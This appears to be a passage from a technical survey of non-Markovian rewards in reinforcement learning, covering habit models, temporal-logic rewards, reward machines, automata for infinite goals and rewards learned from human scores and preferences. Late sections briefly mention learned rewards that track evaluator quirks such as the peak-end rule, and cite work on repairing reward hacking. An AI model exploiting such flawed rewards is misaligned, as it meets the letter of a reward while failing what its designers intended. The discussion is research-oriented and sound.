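In Gruber and Köszegi's model, smokers also harm themselves, judged by their own long-run preferences. At the usual valuations of a human life, that harm is about $30 a pack, roughly 100 times the estimated harm to others. Even a modest present bias then justifies a tax at least $1 a pack higher than Becker and Murphy's model would. This conclusion depends on judging smokers by their long-run preferences instead of by what they want when they light up. Smokers' attempts to quit make that standard reasonable, but their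 responses to taxes don't settle whether it is right, since both models predict much the same responses.

Judging the welfare of a myopic consumer with a habit by what they choose after their tastes have settled does not avoid the problem. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker had conjectured that a single *long-run utility function* would account for such settled choices, but Pollak gave a counterexample in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*. Even where such a function exists, it ranks only settled states. It therefore omits the utility that the consumer who split 8 units evenly lost because of the order in which they consumed them.

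When habits come from other people's consumption, people can each choose correctly and still do badly as a group, because each person treats the common standard as fixed while everyone's spending raises it for others. A tax on consumption could then help even if nobody lacks foresight or self-control. If Zhou's estimate of 18 percent is right, this reason for a tax is weaker than models with purely external habits suggest. But Zhou also found that other people's current spending affects welfare about as much as habit does, which would be a separate reason for a tax.

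Dillenberger and Rozen's gambler can approve in advance of becoming cautious after a disappointment, so refusing to gamble after a loss needn't be a mistake. A homeostatic agent's set points seem to offer a standard that doesn't depend on foresight. An animal that eats something useless because it tastes sweet has made a mistake, whatever it expected. These set points may also change with experience. *Cocaine Addiction as a Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning Disorder* (Keramati, Durand, Girardeau and colleagues, 2017) proposes that cocaine is rewarding because it moves the internal state towards a set point, and that long use slowly shifts that set point. Each dose then relieves a real need by the new standard, even though the animal may have needed no drug by the old one.

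## Goals written as automata and temporal logic

Habit stocks and set points describe agents whose past has shaped what they want. A designer who gives a robot a task must instead specify a goal about the past precisely enough for a computer to calculate rewards from it. The designer can't list a reward for every history, so they need a language in which a short expression covers many histories. Computer scientists have mostly used temporal logic, whose formulas describe when events happen, and finite automata, which read events one at a time and change state in response.

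### Rewards for formulas about the past

Bacchus and colleagues attached rewards to formulas in a logic that describes the past. Besides "and", "or" and "not", the logic has four operators. *Previously* A means that A was true one step ago, *once* A means that A is true now or was true at some earlier step, and *always* A means that A has been true at every step so far. A *since* B means that B was true at some step and A has been true at every step after it. If a formula has reward r, the agent receives r at each step where the formula is true of the history so far. They chose a logic about the past because an agent should usually be rewarded for what has already happened.

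In the coffee robot example, let C stand for a request and D for a delivery. The formula "D and once C" rewards every delivery after the first request, even if nobody asks again. The formula "D and previously (not D since C)" rewards only the first delivery after a request. If somebody asks at step 1 and the robot delivers at steps 3 and 5, the first formula rewards both deliveries and the second rewards only the one at step 3. Deadlines need only a few more formulas. If there are separate rewards for delivering within one, two and three steps of a request, a delivery after one step receives all three rewards and a delivery after three steps receives only the last.

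To write the formula, the designer must also decide exactly what the goal is. Suppose a robot should "get to the window", and in an eight-step run it is there at steps 3, 4 and 7. A formula that is true whenever the robot is at the window gives a reward three times. One that is true only on the first visit gives a reward once. The formula "once at the window" is true from the first visit onward, so it gives a reward six times, at steps 3 to 8.

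Bacchus and colleagues gave an algorithm that translates a decision process with such rewards into an ordinary MDP by attaching to each state a label that records the relevant part of the past. The algorithm finds the labels by working backward from the reward formula, computing what must have been true one step earlier for the formula to be true now.

Suppose the robot earns a reward if a light is on now and a door was open two steps ago. There are four original states, because the light can be on or off and the door open or shut. When the light is off, the robot earns nothing now, so the label only has to record whether the door was open one step ago, which may matter at the next step. When the light is on, the label must also record whether the door was open two steps ago. The two states with the light off therefore need two labels each, and the two with the light on need four each, for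 a total of 12 labeled states.

An optimal policy for the translated process is also optimal for the original one, even compared with policies that use the full history. The agent can follow this policy without storing the history, because each observed transition determines the next label.

### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, made the automaton itself the description of the goal. Their longer treatment, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, defines a simple reward machine by the following parts:

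- a finite set U of machine states, including an initial state u₀
- a set F of final states, which may be empty
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state
- a reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives the reward for the step

Here σ is the set of events that occur during the step, such as "got coffee" or "reached the office". A separate *labelling function* L(s, a, s′) determines these events from the environment's current state, the action and the next state. In the general version, each machine state supplies a memoryless reward function instead of a number for each event, which allows, for example, a small penalty for wasted effort at every step.

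The diner who likes variety needs three machine states.

| Machine state | Diner eats pizza | Diner eats soup |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Go to "last meal pizza", reward 0 | Go to "last meal soup", reward 0 |
| Last meal pizza | Stay, reward 0 | Go to "last meal soup", reward 1 |
| Last meal soup | Go to "last meal pizza", reward 1 | Stay, reward 0 |

On PSPS, the machine moves from the start state to pizza, soup, pizza and soup, and outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1. The total is 3, the number of changes. On PPSS, it outputs 0, 0, 1 and 0.

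A reward machine with one state is a memoryless reward. With more states, it can express any reward that depends only on which of finitely many patterns the past matches, where each pattern is a *regular expression* (a formula built from sequences, alternatives and repetition). Some of these rewards cannot be expressed in the usual temporal logics. For example, a reward machine needs two states to represent a café's offer of every second coffee free, but no formula built from operators like "previously" and "since" can distinguish odd-numbered coffees from even-numbered ones in runs of every length.

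Software can build a reward machine from a goal written in a formal language, so designers don't have to draw the machine by hand. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) proposed reward machines as a *normal form*, a common format into which goals from several such languages can be translated. Researchers then need learning algorithms only for that format.

### The product of environment and machine

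To make the rewards Markov again, one runs the environment and the machine side by side and treats the pair (s, u) as the state. If action a takes the environment from s to s′, the machine moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)). The transition probability of the pair is

p′(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = p(s′ | s, a)

for that u′, and 0 for every other machine state. The reward is δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′)). Everything in this expression belongs to the current step, because the history affects the reward only through u, and u is now part of the state. This is state augmentation with the machine's state as the memory state.

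The diner's environment has one state, so the product has three. With γ = 0.9, the Bellman equation for the state "last meal pizza" is

v(P) = max{0.9v(P), 1 + 0.9v(S)}

and the equation for soup is the same with the letters exchanged. Both values are 10, and the value of the start is 9, because the first meal earns nothing. The best action after either meal is the other meal, which no memoryless reward could make uniquely best in the one-state model.

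### Using the machine's structure

Any standard algorithm can learn in the product, but it treats each pair (s, u) as a single state with no internal structure. This wastes experience, because the environment behaves the same way whatever the machine's state is. Suppose the diner eats soup after pizza and earns 1. A learner that can see the machine also knows that the same soup would have earned 0 at the start and 0 after soup, and which machine state would have followed each time, so it can learn about all three cases from one meal.

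Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method *counterfactual experiences for reward machines* (CRM). After every real step, the agent updates its estimates for all the machine states. If a robot wanders into the office before it has any coffee, an ordinary learner learns only that the office is a bad place to look for coffee. With CRM, the robot also learns how to reach the office when it does have coffee. Combined with tabular Q-learning, CRM still converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, because the imagined experiences have the same transition probabilities as real ones. Replacing the recorded stocks of the agent that played Pong for particular scores relied on the same fact.

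A second method, *hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines* (HRM), learns a separate skill, such as getting coffee, for each transition in the reward machine, and a higher-level policy that chooses among the skills. It often learns quickly, but it learns each skill without accounting for what comes next. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the agent and 10 from the office, and another is 5 steps from the agent and 4 from the office. The agent goes to the first and takes 13 steps to reach the office instead of 9.

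One can also use the machine to provide earlier feedback. Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate a value for each machine state as if the agent could trigger any event at will, and use these values to adjust the reward at every step. In a coffee task with γ = 0.9, the adjustment adds exactly 0.9 to the return of every run, so it cannot change which policy is best. The individual rewards can look strange, though, since the agent immediately receives a reward of 0.9 or 1 for breaking an ornament, which ends the task in failure.

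### What the experiments found

Toro Icarte and colleagues also gave their baseline learners the machine's state, so the experiments test the value of knowing the machine's structure rather than of having memory. CRM and HRM did better than the baselines in every experiment. Across 60 runs in an office grid with four delivery and patrol tasks, CRM quickly learned to perform all the tasks optimally. HRM learned faster at first but settled on worse policies. The adjusted rewards helped in the grids but not in environments with continuous states.

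Results differed most on a task in which a simulated robot with six joints had to run back and forth between two points for 1,000 steps. By the end of training, the robot averaged about 9 laps with CRM and about 6 with HRM. The baseline was still no better than random after 30 million training steps, which took more than three days. With HRM, the robot ran at full speed into each turning point and overshot, while with CRM it learned to brake first.

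CRM helps less when working on one task rarely teaches the agent about another. When the same robot had to pass a chain of five checkpoints, with the main reward only at the last, HRM finished in under 90 steps. CRM was unreliable and took 120 steps in some runs.

These gains require more computing time, because the agent performs an update for each machine state or transition. A single office task took 12 seconds with CRM instead of 2.5, and learning ten tasks in a Minecraft-like grid took 49 minutes instead of 1.3. The extra computation is worthwhile for a physical robot, whose every step is slow and causes wear, but less so in a fast simulator.

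### Learning the environment once

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* takes the separation of environment and machine further. Its algorithm, QR-Max, builds on R-Max, which estimates transition probabilities and assumes that anything it hasn't tried often enough is as good as possible. This optimism drives the agent to explore. QR-Max keeps one set of estimates for the environment and another for the machine:

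P(s′, u′ | s, u, a) = P(s′ | s, a) P(u′ | s′, u)

Suppose there are 100 environment states, four actions and five machine states, and that 39 trials are enough to learn what an action does in a given state. R-Max on the product needs 100 × 5 × 4 × 39 = 78,000 trials. QR-Max needs 100 × 4 × 39 = 15,600 trials to learn the environment. Because the machine is deterministic, QR-Max needs only one observation for each of the 500 combinations of machine state and next environment state, which brings its total to 16,100.

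The experiments measured the number of steps, averaged over ten runs, before the learned policy performed as well as an optimal one. QRM, the original algorithm from 2018, is equivalent to CRM in small problems like these.

| Task | QR-Max | QR-Max with the machine given | R-Max on the product | QRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect a letter and coffee, then deliver both | 14,483 | 4,150 | 49,759 | 162,040 |
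| Office tasks among breakable ornaments | 24,222 | 3,125 | 272,080 | 225,140 |
| Maze with a good and a bad coffee machine | 20,150 | 5,630 | 82,000 | 9,910,340 |

QRM's ten million steps in the maze reflect a failure to explore. It kept returning to the bad coffee machine, which was closer and gave a reward of 1, while the good one gave 1,000. R-Max avoided this failure without the separation, so QRM's result is weak evidence of the separation's effect. The comparison with R-Max is fairer, and in it the separation reduces the number of steps by a factor of 3 to 11.

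QR-Max also has a guarantee of a kind known as PAC, for "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps at which its policy is more than ε worse than optimal is at most of the order of

(HU / p) log(U / δ)

U is the number of trials needed to learn both parts, 16,100 in the example. H is a planning horizon, and p is a lower limit on the chance that a bad policy soon leads to something unknown. With rewards up to 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, H is 53 and p is 0.005, so HU/p is about 170 million. The guarantee is far too loose to predict the results in the table, and the experimenters chose the figure of 39 trials from experience, not from the theorem. The theorem does establish how the difficulty grows, since extra machine states no longer multiply the number of trials needed to learn the environment.

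### Temporal logic, with and without an end

*Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is the most common logic for describing goals of this kind, and its operators usually refer to the future. The basic operators are *next* and *until*, which can be used to define F ("eventually") and G ("always from now on"). The meaning of a formula can depend on whether the run ends.

| Formula | If the run never ends | If the run ends |
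|---|---|---|
| F pizza | The diner eats pizza at least once | The same |
| G F pizza | The diner eats pizza infinitely often | The last meal is pizza |
| F G pizza | From some day on, the diner eats only pizza | The last meal is pizza |

A diner who alternates forever satisfies the first two formulas but not the third. On a run that ends, the second and third are equivalent, because each holds exactly when the last meal is pizza. G F pizza requires that on every day, including the last, the diner eats pizza that day or later. F G pizza requires an unbroken series of pizzas up to the end, and one pizza on the last day is enough.

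For finite runs, every LTL formula has an equivalent finite automaton, which a designer can turn into a reward machine. Infinite runs are harder to handle, and reward machines cannot express some goals even when runs are finite.

### Counting and retracing

Like any finite automaton, a reward machine can't count without limit, so it can't check for equal numbers of pizzas and soups on menus of every length. It can do so for menus of up to 30 days, but a higher limit requires more states.

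*Counting reward automata* solve this by adding counters. One counter can hold the diner's surplus of pizzas, and with two or more counters such an automaton can, in principle, perform any computation. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a single *stack* instead, which is a list that the machine can read and change only at the top, like a pile of plates. A stack is more powerful than one counter and less powerful than two.

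The main example is an agent that must find treasure in a maze and return by the same route. On the way in, the machine adds each move to the stack. If the agent goes up, up and right, the top of the stack is "right", so the first correct move back is left. The machine then removes that entry, and the next two correct moves are down. A stack also suits a diner's preference for a menu whose second half mirrors the first. It doesn't suit a preference for a second half that repeats the first in the same order, because the earliest meal is at the bottom of the stack.

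The drawback is that the policy can be very large. After up to 20 moves in four directions, the stack can contain about 1.47 trillion different sequences, and a policy that depends on the whole stack must specify what to do for each one in every position. In the maze, however, only the top entry matters for the next move, which leaves five possibilities, including an empty stack. Varricchione and colleagues therefore define policies that depend only on the top k entries. Counting automata can't be simplified this way, because any that checks mirrored sequences needs a number of counter settings that grows exponentially with the length of the sequences.

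Varricchione and colleagues also give a test for whether seeing the top k entries is enough. It involves solving the full problem with a limit on the height of the stack, then checking that situations with the same top entries have the same value and the same best actions. Passing is sufficient, but the top k entries can also be enough when the test fails. In the maze, two stacks with the same top entry can represent a short and a long way home, so their values differ even though the best move is the same. The test also requires solving the large problem that using a smaller policy was meant to avoid.

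### Goals that no finite run can settle

A guard robot should keep checking a gate forever, a goal written as G F gate. No finite history can satisfy or violate this formula, because the robot can always stop checking later or start again. The robot must therefore receive rewards during the run. The standard tool is a *Büchi automaton*, which accepts an infinite run if the run uses certain transitions, called accepting transitions, infinitely often. The obvious approach is to give a reward of 1 for each accepting transition.

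With discounting, this can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose one policy checks the gate at each of the first ten steps and then gets stuck permanently, while another checks it every 20 steps forever. Only the second satisfies the formula, but the first can earn a higher discounted return.

| Discount factor | Ten checks, then stuck | A check every 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 4.5 |
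| 0.999 | 10.0 | 49.5 |

A discount factor γ close enough to 1 gives the right ranking, but how close it must be depends on the environment, which the learner doesn't know. Learning also tends to become slower and less stable as γ approaches 1.

A second problem is that no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a number of steps fixed in advance by the size of the problem and the accuracy required. Suppose the robot can reach the gate through either of two corridors. One is perfectly safe, but each trip through the other carries a one-in-a-million chance of permanent breakdown. Always using the safe corridor satisfies the goal with probability 1, while always using the risky one satisfies it with probability 0, because the robot will eventually break down. Yet after 10,000 trips through the risky corridor, the robot still has a 99 percent chance of not having broken down. If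 the risk were a thousand times smaller, the robot would need about a thousand times as many trips to notice it. QR-Max can guarantee a nearly optimal policy within a fixed number of steps only because discounting makes distant breakdowns unimportant.

### Average reward without resets

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by replacing the discounted return with the long-run average reward and restricting the goals and environments it considers. In the gate example, the average reward is 0 for the robot that gets stuck and 1/20 for the other.

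Their goals must be *absolute liveness* properties, which remain true if one adds any finite stretch of behaviour at the beginning. All three formulas in the pizza table qualify on endless runs, but "never leave the room" does not. The long-run average suits such goals because it is also unaffected by any finite stretch at the beginning. The environment must be *communicating*, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. This rules out permanent breakdowns, so every such goal is achievable either with probability 1 or not at all.

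However, the product of the environment and the automaton may not be communicating. Suppose a diner must eventually settle on one of two dishes and eat it forever. The automaton guesses which dish and can't change its guess. An agent that learns over a single unbroken lifetime would then never find out about the other dish. Earlier methods avoid this by restarting the whole environment from time to time, which is easy in a simulation but not in a power station.

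Kazemi and colleagues instead add an action that returns only the automaton to its initial state. Resetting discards the automaton's record of the past, which is harmless because the goal doesn't depend on any finite stretch of it. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition and a negative reward c for each reset. If resets make up a share p of all steps, the average reward per step is at most pc + (1 − p). With one reset every 100 steps, this is negative whenever c is below −99, and an agent that stops resetting can always get at least 0. So if the penalty is large enough, an optimal policy resets only finitely often and achieves the goal if possible.

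They prove that an average-reward version of Q-learning converges to such a policy, but only in the limit, with no bound on the number of steps. The size of the penalty needed also depends on the unknown environment. In the experiments, they left it at −1 for most problems but set it to −150 for one.

The proof covers policies that use only the current states of the environment and the automaton. Without this restriction, a diner with the goal F G pizza could eat one pizza and a soup, then two pizzas and a soup, then three, and so on. This diner never settles on pizza and so fails the goal, but the average reward still approaches 1, the same as for eating pizza forever, because the soups and resets become ever rarer.

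Unlimited memory can also be useful. Suppose a courier earns 1 for each step spent working and must visit an inspector infinitely often, and each visit takes two unpaid steps. Working k steps between visits earns an average of k/(k + 2) per step, which is 0.9 for k = 18 and 0.99 for k = 198. Only a courier who keeps lengthening the gaps between visits can average 1 while still meeting the requirement. Kazemi and colleagues give a method that uses finite memory to get as close to the best average as the designer wants.

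To test learning without restarts, the researchers tried 200 random combinations of settings for each method on each problem, with 10 million training steps per combination. On many problems, two earlier methods based on discounting failed with every combination, while the new method succeeded with at least some on every problem. When the researchers let the earlier methods restart the environment, the results were mixed. The new method took 1 second on a small frozen-lake grid, where the others took 20 and 10 seconds, but it took 16 seconds on a larger double grid, where the others took about 3. Its advantage is therefore that it needs no restarts, rather than that it is faster.

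### Who supplies the events?

All these methods assume that something reports the relevant events correctly. In a grid, the labelling function can be a list of locations. For a robot with a camera, recognizing that somebody has asked for coffee may be harder than delivering the coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that they assume perfect event detectors, and that it is unclear which state the machine should move to if a detector sometimes fails.

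Detection errors matter more here than with a memoryless reward, because one error can leave the machine in the wrong state and affect later rewards. If a detector mistakes the second meal in PSPS for pizza, the meal machine reads PPPS and gives a reward of 1 instead of 3. It returns to the correct state after the next correct reading. But if a machine fails to register that a robot has picked up coffee, it may never return to the correct state, and the robot can then deliver the coffee correctly and receive no reward.

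The number of machine states can also grow exponentially. A machine that tracks at every step whether a door was open ten steps ago must record the door's position at each of the last ten steps, which requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Combining simple tasks has a similar effect. One of Toro Icarte and colleagues' tasks is to touch a red ball then a green one, blue then cyan, and magenta then yellow, with the three pairs in any order relative to each other. Each pair has three stages, so the machine must distinguish 3³ = 27 situations, and CRM updates its estimates for nearly all of them after every step. QR-Max reduces the number of real steps needed in such cases, but its table of values still has an entry for every combination of environment state, machine state and action.

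*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) replaces labels with *guards*, formulas that refer directly to the environment's state. Each transition has a guard, and in every machine state exactly one transition must apply to each possible input. Instead of relying on a label "in the left office", the machine checks whether the robot's coordinates satisfy, say, 2 ≤ x < 3 and 5 ≤ y < 6. The machines therefore work with standard environments, which report only a state and a reward.

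In one test, a robot had to visit two offices in order and return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10. Given the machine, Krug and Neider's algorithm performed exactly as well as QRM with labels, as expected, because each guard serves the same purpose as a label. A standard deep-learning agent that could see the last 100 observations did worse than either, evidently because it didn't know which of them mattered.

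This approach is most useful when a short formula over the state variables can describe the event. Coordinates can describe a location this way, but no short formula about pixel brightness can identify a cup of coffee. A guard written with coordinates also ties the goal to one floor plan, whereas the label "office" can stay the same when the office moves. These guards depend only on the state the agent reaches, not on the action that led there. In the diner's one-state model, the state is the same after pizza and soup, so no guard can distinguish the two meals unless the modeller first adds the latest meal to the state.

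Krug and Neider also have a version that learns the machine from experience. It still needs a list of possible guards or a template for them, such as a box with unknown edges, and it can find the right machine only if the true guards are on the list or fit the template. With finitely many environment states and a table of values, their algorithms converge to an optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning. With continuous states they use neural networks, which don't have this guarantee. The resulting policies were good but not optimal. Guards don't change the number of machine states, so the task with three pairs of balls would still have 27 situations to distinguish.

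## Learning a history-dependent goal from data

People who can't state a goal precisely enough to write it as a formula or an automaton can often score a run or say which of two runs they prefer. A program that learns from these judgements has to infer both what the person values and which parts of the past affect that value.

### What a memoryless learner misses

The diner who likes variety gives PSPS a score of 3 and PPSS a score of 1. The two menus contain the same meals, so a learner limited to memoryless rewards must predict the same score for both. If the diner scores all sixteen four-day menus, the least-squares fit gives each meal a reward of 0.375 and so predicts 1.5 for every menu. Having the diner score every menu many more times would not change this fit.

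Comparisons don't help either. Most methods that learn from them use the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which a person prefers run A to run B with probability

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

where R is the total reward of a run. For PSPS and PPSS this is ½ whatever the rewards for pizza and soup are, even if the diner has chosen PSPS a thousand times in a row.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the memoryless assumption. Its network scores each step from that step's features and then combines the scores, so history can affect a step's score only if the designer includes it in the features.

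### Scores for whole trajectories

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, dropped this assumption. In *multiple instance learning*, a program sees labels for bags of items but not for the items themselves. Here each trajectory is a bag, its steps are the items, and the person's score is the label. The model of the score is

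G = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), with hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

where h is a memory state. The learner searches for the reward R, the update rule δ and the initial memory that together minimize the squared error in the predicted scores. For the memory, Early and colleagues used an LSTM, a neural network that carries a list of numbers forward and revises it at each step.

They compared three designs with a memoryless baseline. The first predicts only the score and defines each step's reward as the change in predicted score when that step is added, as in Bowling and colleagues' construction. The second predicts a reward for each step and adds up the rewards. The third does the same but also feeds the current step directly to the reward predictor, so the memory only needs to hold information about earlier steps.

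In four of the five tasks, an agent that sees only its own position looks for treasure. Depending on the task, the treasure gives a reward of −1 per step until step 50 and +1 afterwards, moves from side to side, gives a reward only after the agent has collected a key, or gives a reward in proportion to the time the agent has spent at a charger. In the fifth task, a lunar lander must spend 50 steps on its pad and then take off and hover. The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted scores on new trajectories.

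| Task | No memory | Score only | Step rewards | Step rewards, with current step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed treasure | 130.8 | 3.15 | 7.31 | 0.61 |
| Moving treasure | 22.2 | 13.0 | 11.1 | 5.31 |
| Key | 7.76 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Charger | 7.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Lunar lander | 2.30 | 0.42 | 1.22 | 0.50 |

Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards, adding the learned memory to the agent's state. Agents trained with the third design performed best. On the timed treasure and lander tasks, they outperformed agents that had the true reward and the true memory state, apparently because the learned versions were easier to learn from.

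These are strong results, but programs supplied all the scores, and the researchers knew in advance that a memory of two numbers would be enough. People would also score less consistently, but when the researchers swapped labels at random, they generally had to swap at least 30 percent before the third design did as badly as the memoryless baseline with correct labels.

### Do human judgements need memory?

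*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) uses real people's comparisons of short clips. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the total reward with a weighted sum, Σ wₜrₜ. The reward rₜ can depend on everything in the clip up to step t, and the weight wₜ can depend on the whole clip.

To calculate the weights, the network computes how relevant each step is to every step in the clip, then averages these values. Suppose a clip has two steps, with relevance 0.2 and 0.8 to the first step and 0.4 and 0.6 to the second. Their weights are then 0.3 and 0.7. If the rewards are 1 and −1, the clip scores −0.4, whereas equal weights would give 0. When an agent trains on the learned reward, however, it receives rₜ without the weight, and the network's input covers only as many past steps as a clip contains.

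The next table gives average performance over eight runs for agents trained on each kind of reward.

| Tasks | Task's own reward | Memoryless model | LSTM model | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze navigation | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to history-dependent rewards and unequal weights. I think the evidence that history-dependent rewards helped is weak. The LSTM model also has memory, yet it did little better than the memoryless model in the mazes and worse with the robot arm. The tasks' own rewards are memoryless and gave the best averages, so the tasks don't require a history-dependent goal. The transformer may instead be better at identifying which moments decided a person's choice.

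Psychology provides a more direct reason to expect history-dependent judgements. According to the *peak-end rule*, people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. But a designer may not want a robot to learn this pattern. If evaluators forgive early mistakes when a clip ends well, an accurate model of their judgements will reward good endings. Early and colleagues' memory state can represent either a fact about the world or a quirk of the evaluator. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which, just as choices alone may not be enough to distinguish beliefs from tastes.

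*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that comparing full trajectories makes it harder to tell which steps were responsible for a preference. Shorter clips make this easier, but a clip that begins after somebody has asked for coffee leaves out the request that made the delivery good.

*PrefMoE* (2026) describes PrefMMT, a successor to Preference Transformer that models states and actions as separate streams and then models how they interact. Both models fit a single reward to everyone's labels. If half the labellers prefer variety and half prefer repetition, that reward may favour neither. *PrefMoE* instead combines several expert networks that can capture different criteria.

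*RLAF* (2025) replaces the human evaluator with an automaton, which ranks runs by measures such as how many subtasks the agent has completed. The learned policy is provably close to optimal if the preferences are consistent, the reward model is expressive enough and the agent explores enough. The method needs the automaton in advance, though, so it trains an agent on a goal that is already known.

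### Preferences over endless runs

In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a model they call a *Markov decision contest*, an agent doesn't need a history-dependent policy to satisfy the comparisons it learns from. A number M(z, z′) gives the strength of the preference for one state-action pair z over another, z′. One policy does at least as well as another if the average of M(z, z′) is not negative when z is drawn from the first policy's long-run behavior and z′ from the second's. An optimal policy does at least as well as every other policy.

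Such preferences can be circular. Suppose most customers prefer pizza to soup, soup to curry and curry to pizza, all by the same margin. No reward function can represent these preferences, but serving each dish a third of the time is optimal because no other policy beats it.

As with memoryless rewards, memory can't help here, because only the long-run share of each state-action pair matters, and a memoryless policy can match any achievable set of shares. Finding an optimal policy also takes little computation. With 20 states and four actions, Colaço Carr and colleagues' linear program has only 101 variables, while the standard method would have to consider every deterministic memoryless policy.

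The theorem doesn't remove the diner's need for memory, because a contest over single meals treats alternating between pizza and soup the same as endlessly repeating a month of pizza followed by a month of soup. Adding yesterday's meal to the state could separate the two patterns, but it would violate the assumption that every deterministic memoryless policy settles into the same group of states wherever it starts. A diner who always repeats yesterday's meal is stuck with whichever dish came first. A small chance that the kitchen serves the wrong dish would restore the assumption. Earlier models did compare whole histories, but only over a fixed number of steps and without a guarantee that memoryless policies are good enough.

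### Inferring a reward machine

Several methods infer a reward machine, whose states a designer can inspect, because a neural network's memory can be hard to interpret. The agent records the events in each run and whether the run succeeded, failed or remained unfinished. A program then searches for a small machine that classifies every run correctly, and searches again when the agent finds a run that the machine misclassifies. If a run with the events "coffee, office" succeeds but a run with only "office" doesn't, the machine needs a state that records that the coffee event has happened.

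Wrong event labels undermine this method, because one false report of coffee can make a correct machine look wrong. Such reports can be common even with a good sensor. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where 2 of 108 cells contain coffee and the sensor is right 99 percent of the time, whether or not coffee is present. When the sensor reports coffee, coffee is present with a probability of only 65 percent.

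The Prob-IRM method calculates these probabilities and uses them to sample ten possible versions of each run. A logic program then searches for the machine with the smallest sum of length and penalties for unexplained examples. The program can therefore ignore an unlikely example instead of adding states to explain it. While acting, the agent keeps a probability for each machine state.

In the main tests, only the sensors for the first required events were noisy. Prob-IRM performed about as well as agents given a correct machine, except when the agent had to visit four places in order and sensor reports were right only 80 percent of the time. A method that treated every report as true did much worse with noise. An agent with an LSTM instead of a machine failed at all three office tasks, though it eventually solved some others.

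Long tasks remain difficult. With 80 percent reliability, performance was good for sequences of up to three places, began to fall at four and collapsed at five. If each of five reports is independently right 80 percent of the time, only about a third of successful runs are free of errors. Prob-IRM also assumes that the agent knows for certain when a run has ended and whether it succeeded.

### Machines from language and images

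A designer who can describe the goal in words doesn't have to infer it from runs. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) use a language model to turn a description into a reward machine, and detect the events with a model that reads images. Across 12 tasks with ten attempts each, 114 of the 120 generated machines gave the same result as an expert's machine on every sequence of events, and the other six were malformed.

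To test the image labels separately, the researchers trained agents with expert-written machines. The agents succeeded 95 to 100 percent of the time in a simple grid and 56 to 93 percent in a 3D world, where the best method without a machine reached 18 to 44 percent. In the robot scenes, the agent opened a drawer and a window 98 percent of the time, but closed and locked them only 53 percent of the time because the image model had trouble telling when they were closed. With perfect labels, it closed and locked them 97 percent of the time.

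Parac, Ardon and colleagues also tested how well the image model could estimate progress by itself. For the task "reach a triangle, then a circle", its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the true order of the images. The correlation rose to 0.88 when visited objects turned yellow, and to 0.99 when the researchers split the run at the first completed goal. This is good evidence that separating memory from recognition helps. The method still needs some correctly labelled runs to estimate the image model's error rates.

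### Learning memory from reward

An agent that receives rewards can learn what to remember without first modeling the goal. The method in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* treats each memory update as a random choice, like an action. After a run, it makes each memory update and each action more likely in proportion to the rewards that followed.

The method provably approaches a point where small changes no longer improve the expected return, but this may not be the best policy. The guarantee also weakens quickly as runs get longer. Doubling the length of a run multiplies the main error term by about 11, and because that term shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, compensating requires 128 times as many runs. In the experiments, performance fluctuated considerably on the navigation tasks.

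Whether an agent learns the right memory also depends on what it is rewarded for. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, tested five kinds of neural memory and a memoryless agent, with and without a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations. In one task, the agent had to find an invisible path through a maze, and each wrong step sent it back to the start. The bonus raised the success rate of one recent architecture from 17 to 63 percent, but raised an LSTM's only from 14 to 17 percent. Both agents saw more of the maze with the bonus, but the LSTM couldn't use what it saw.

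In another task, the agent had to look at an object and later choose the matching side of a junction. The bonus raised the LSTM's success rate from 50 percent, which is chance, to 98 percent. Remembering one object is easy once the agent has learned to look for it. The bonus had almost no effect when the agent had to repeat a sequence that it would see regardless of its actions.

In the maze, the effect of frequent rewards depended on what they rewarded. Small rewards for progress along the path raised the first architecture's success rate to 67 percent without any bonus, while equally frequent rewards for re-entering familiar cells reduced it to 2 percent.

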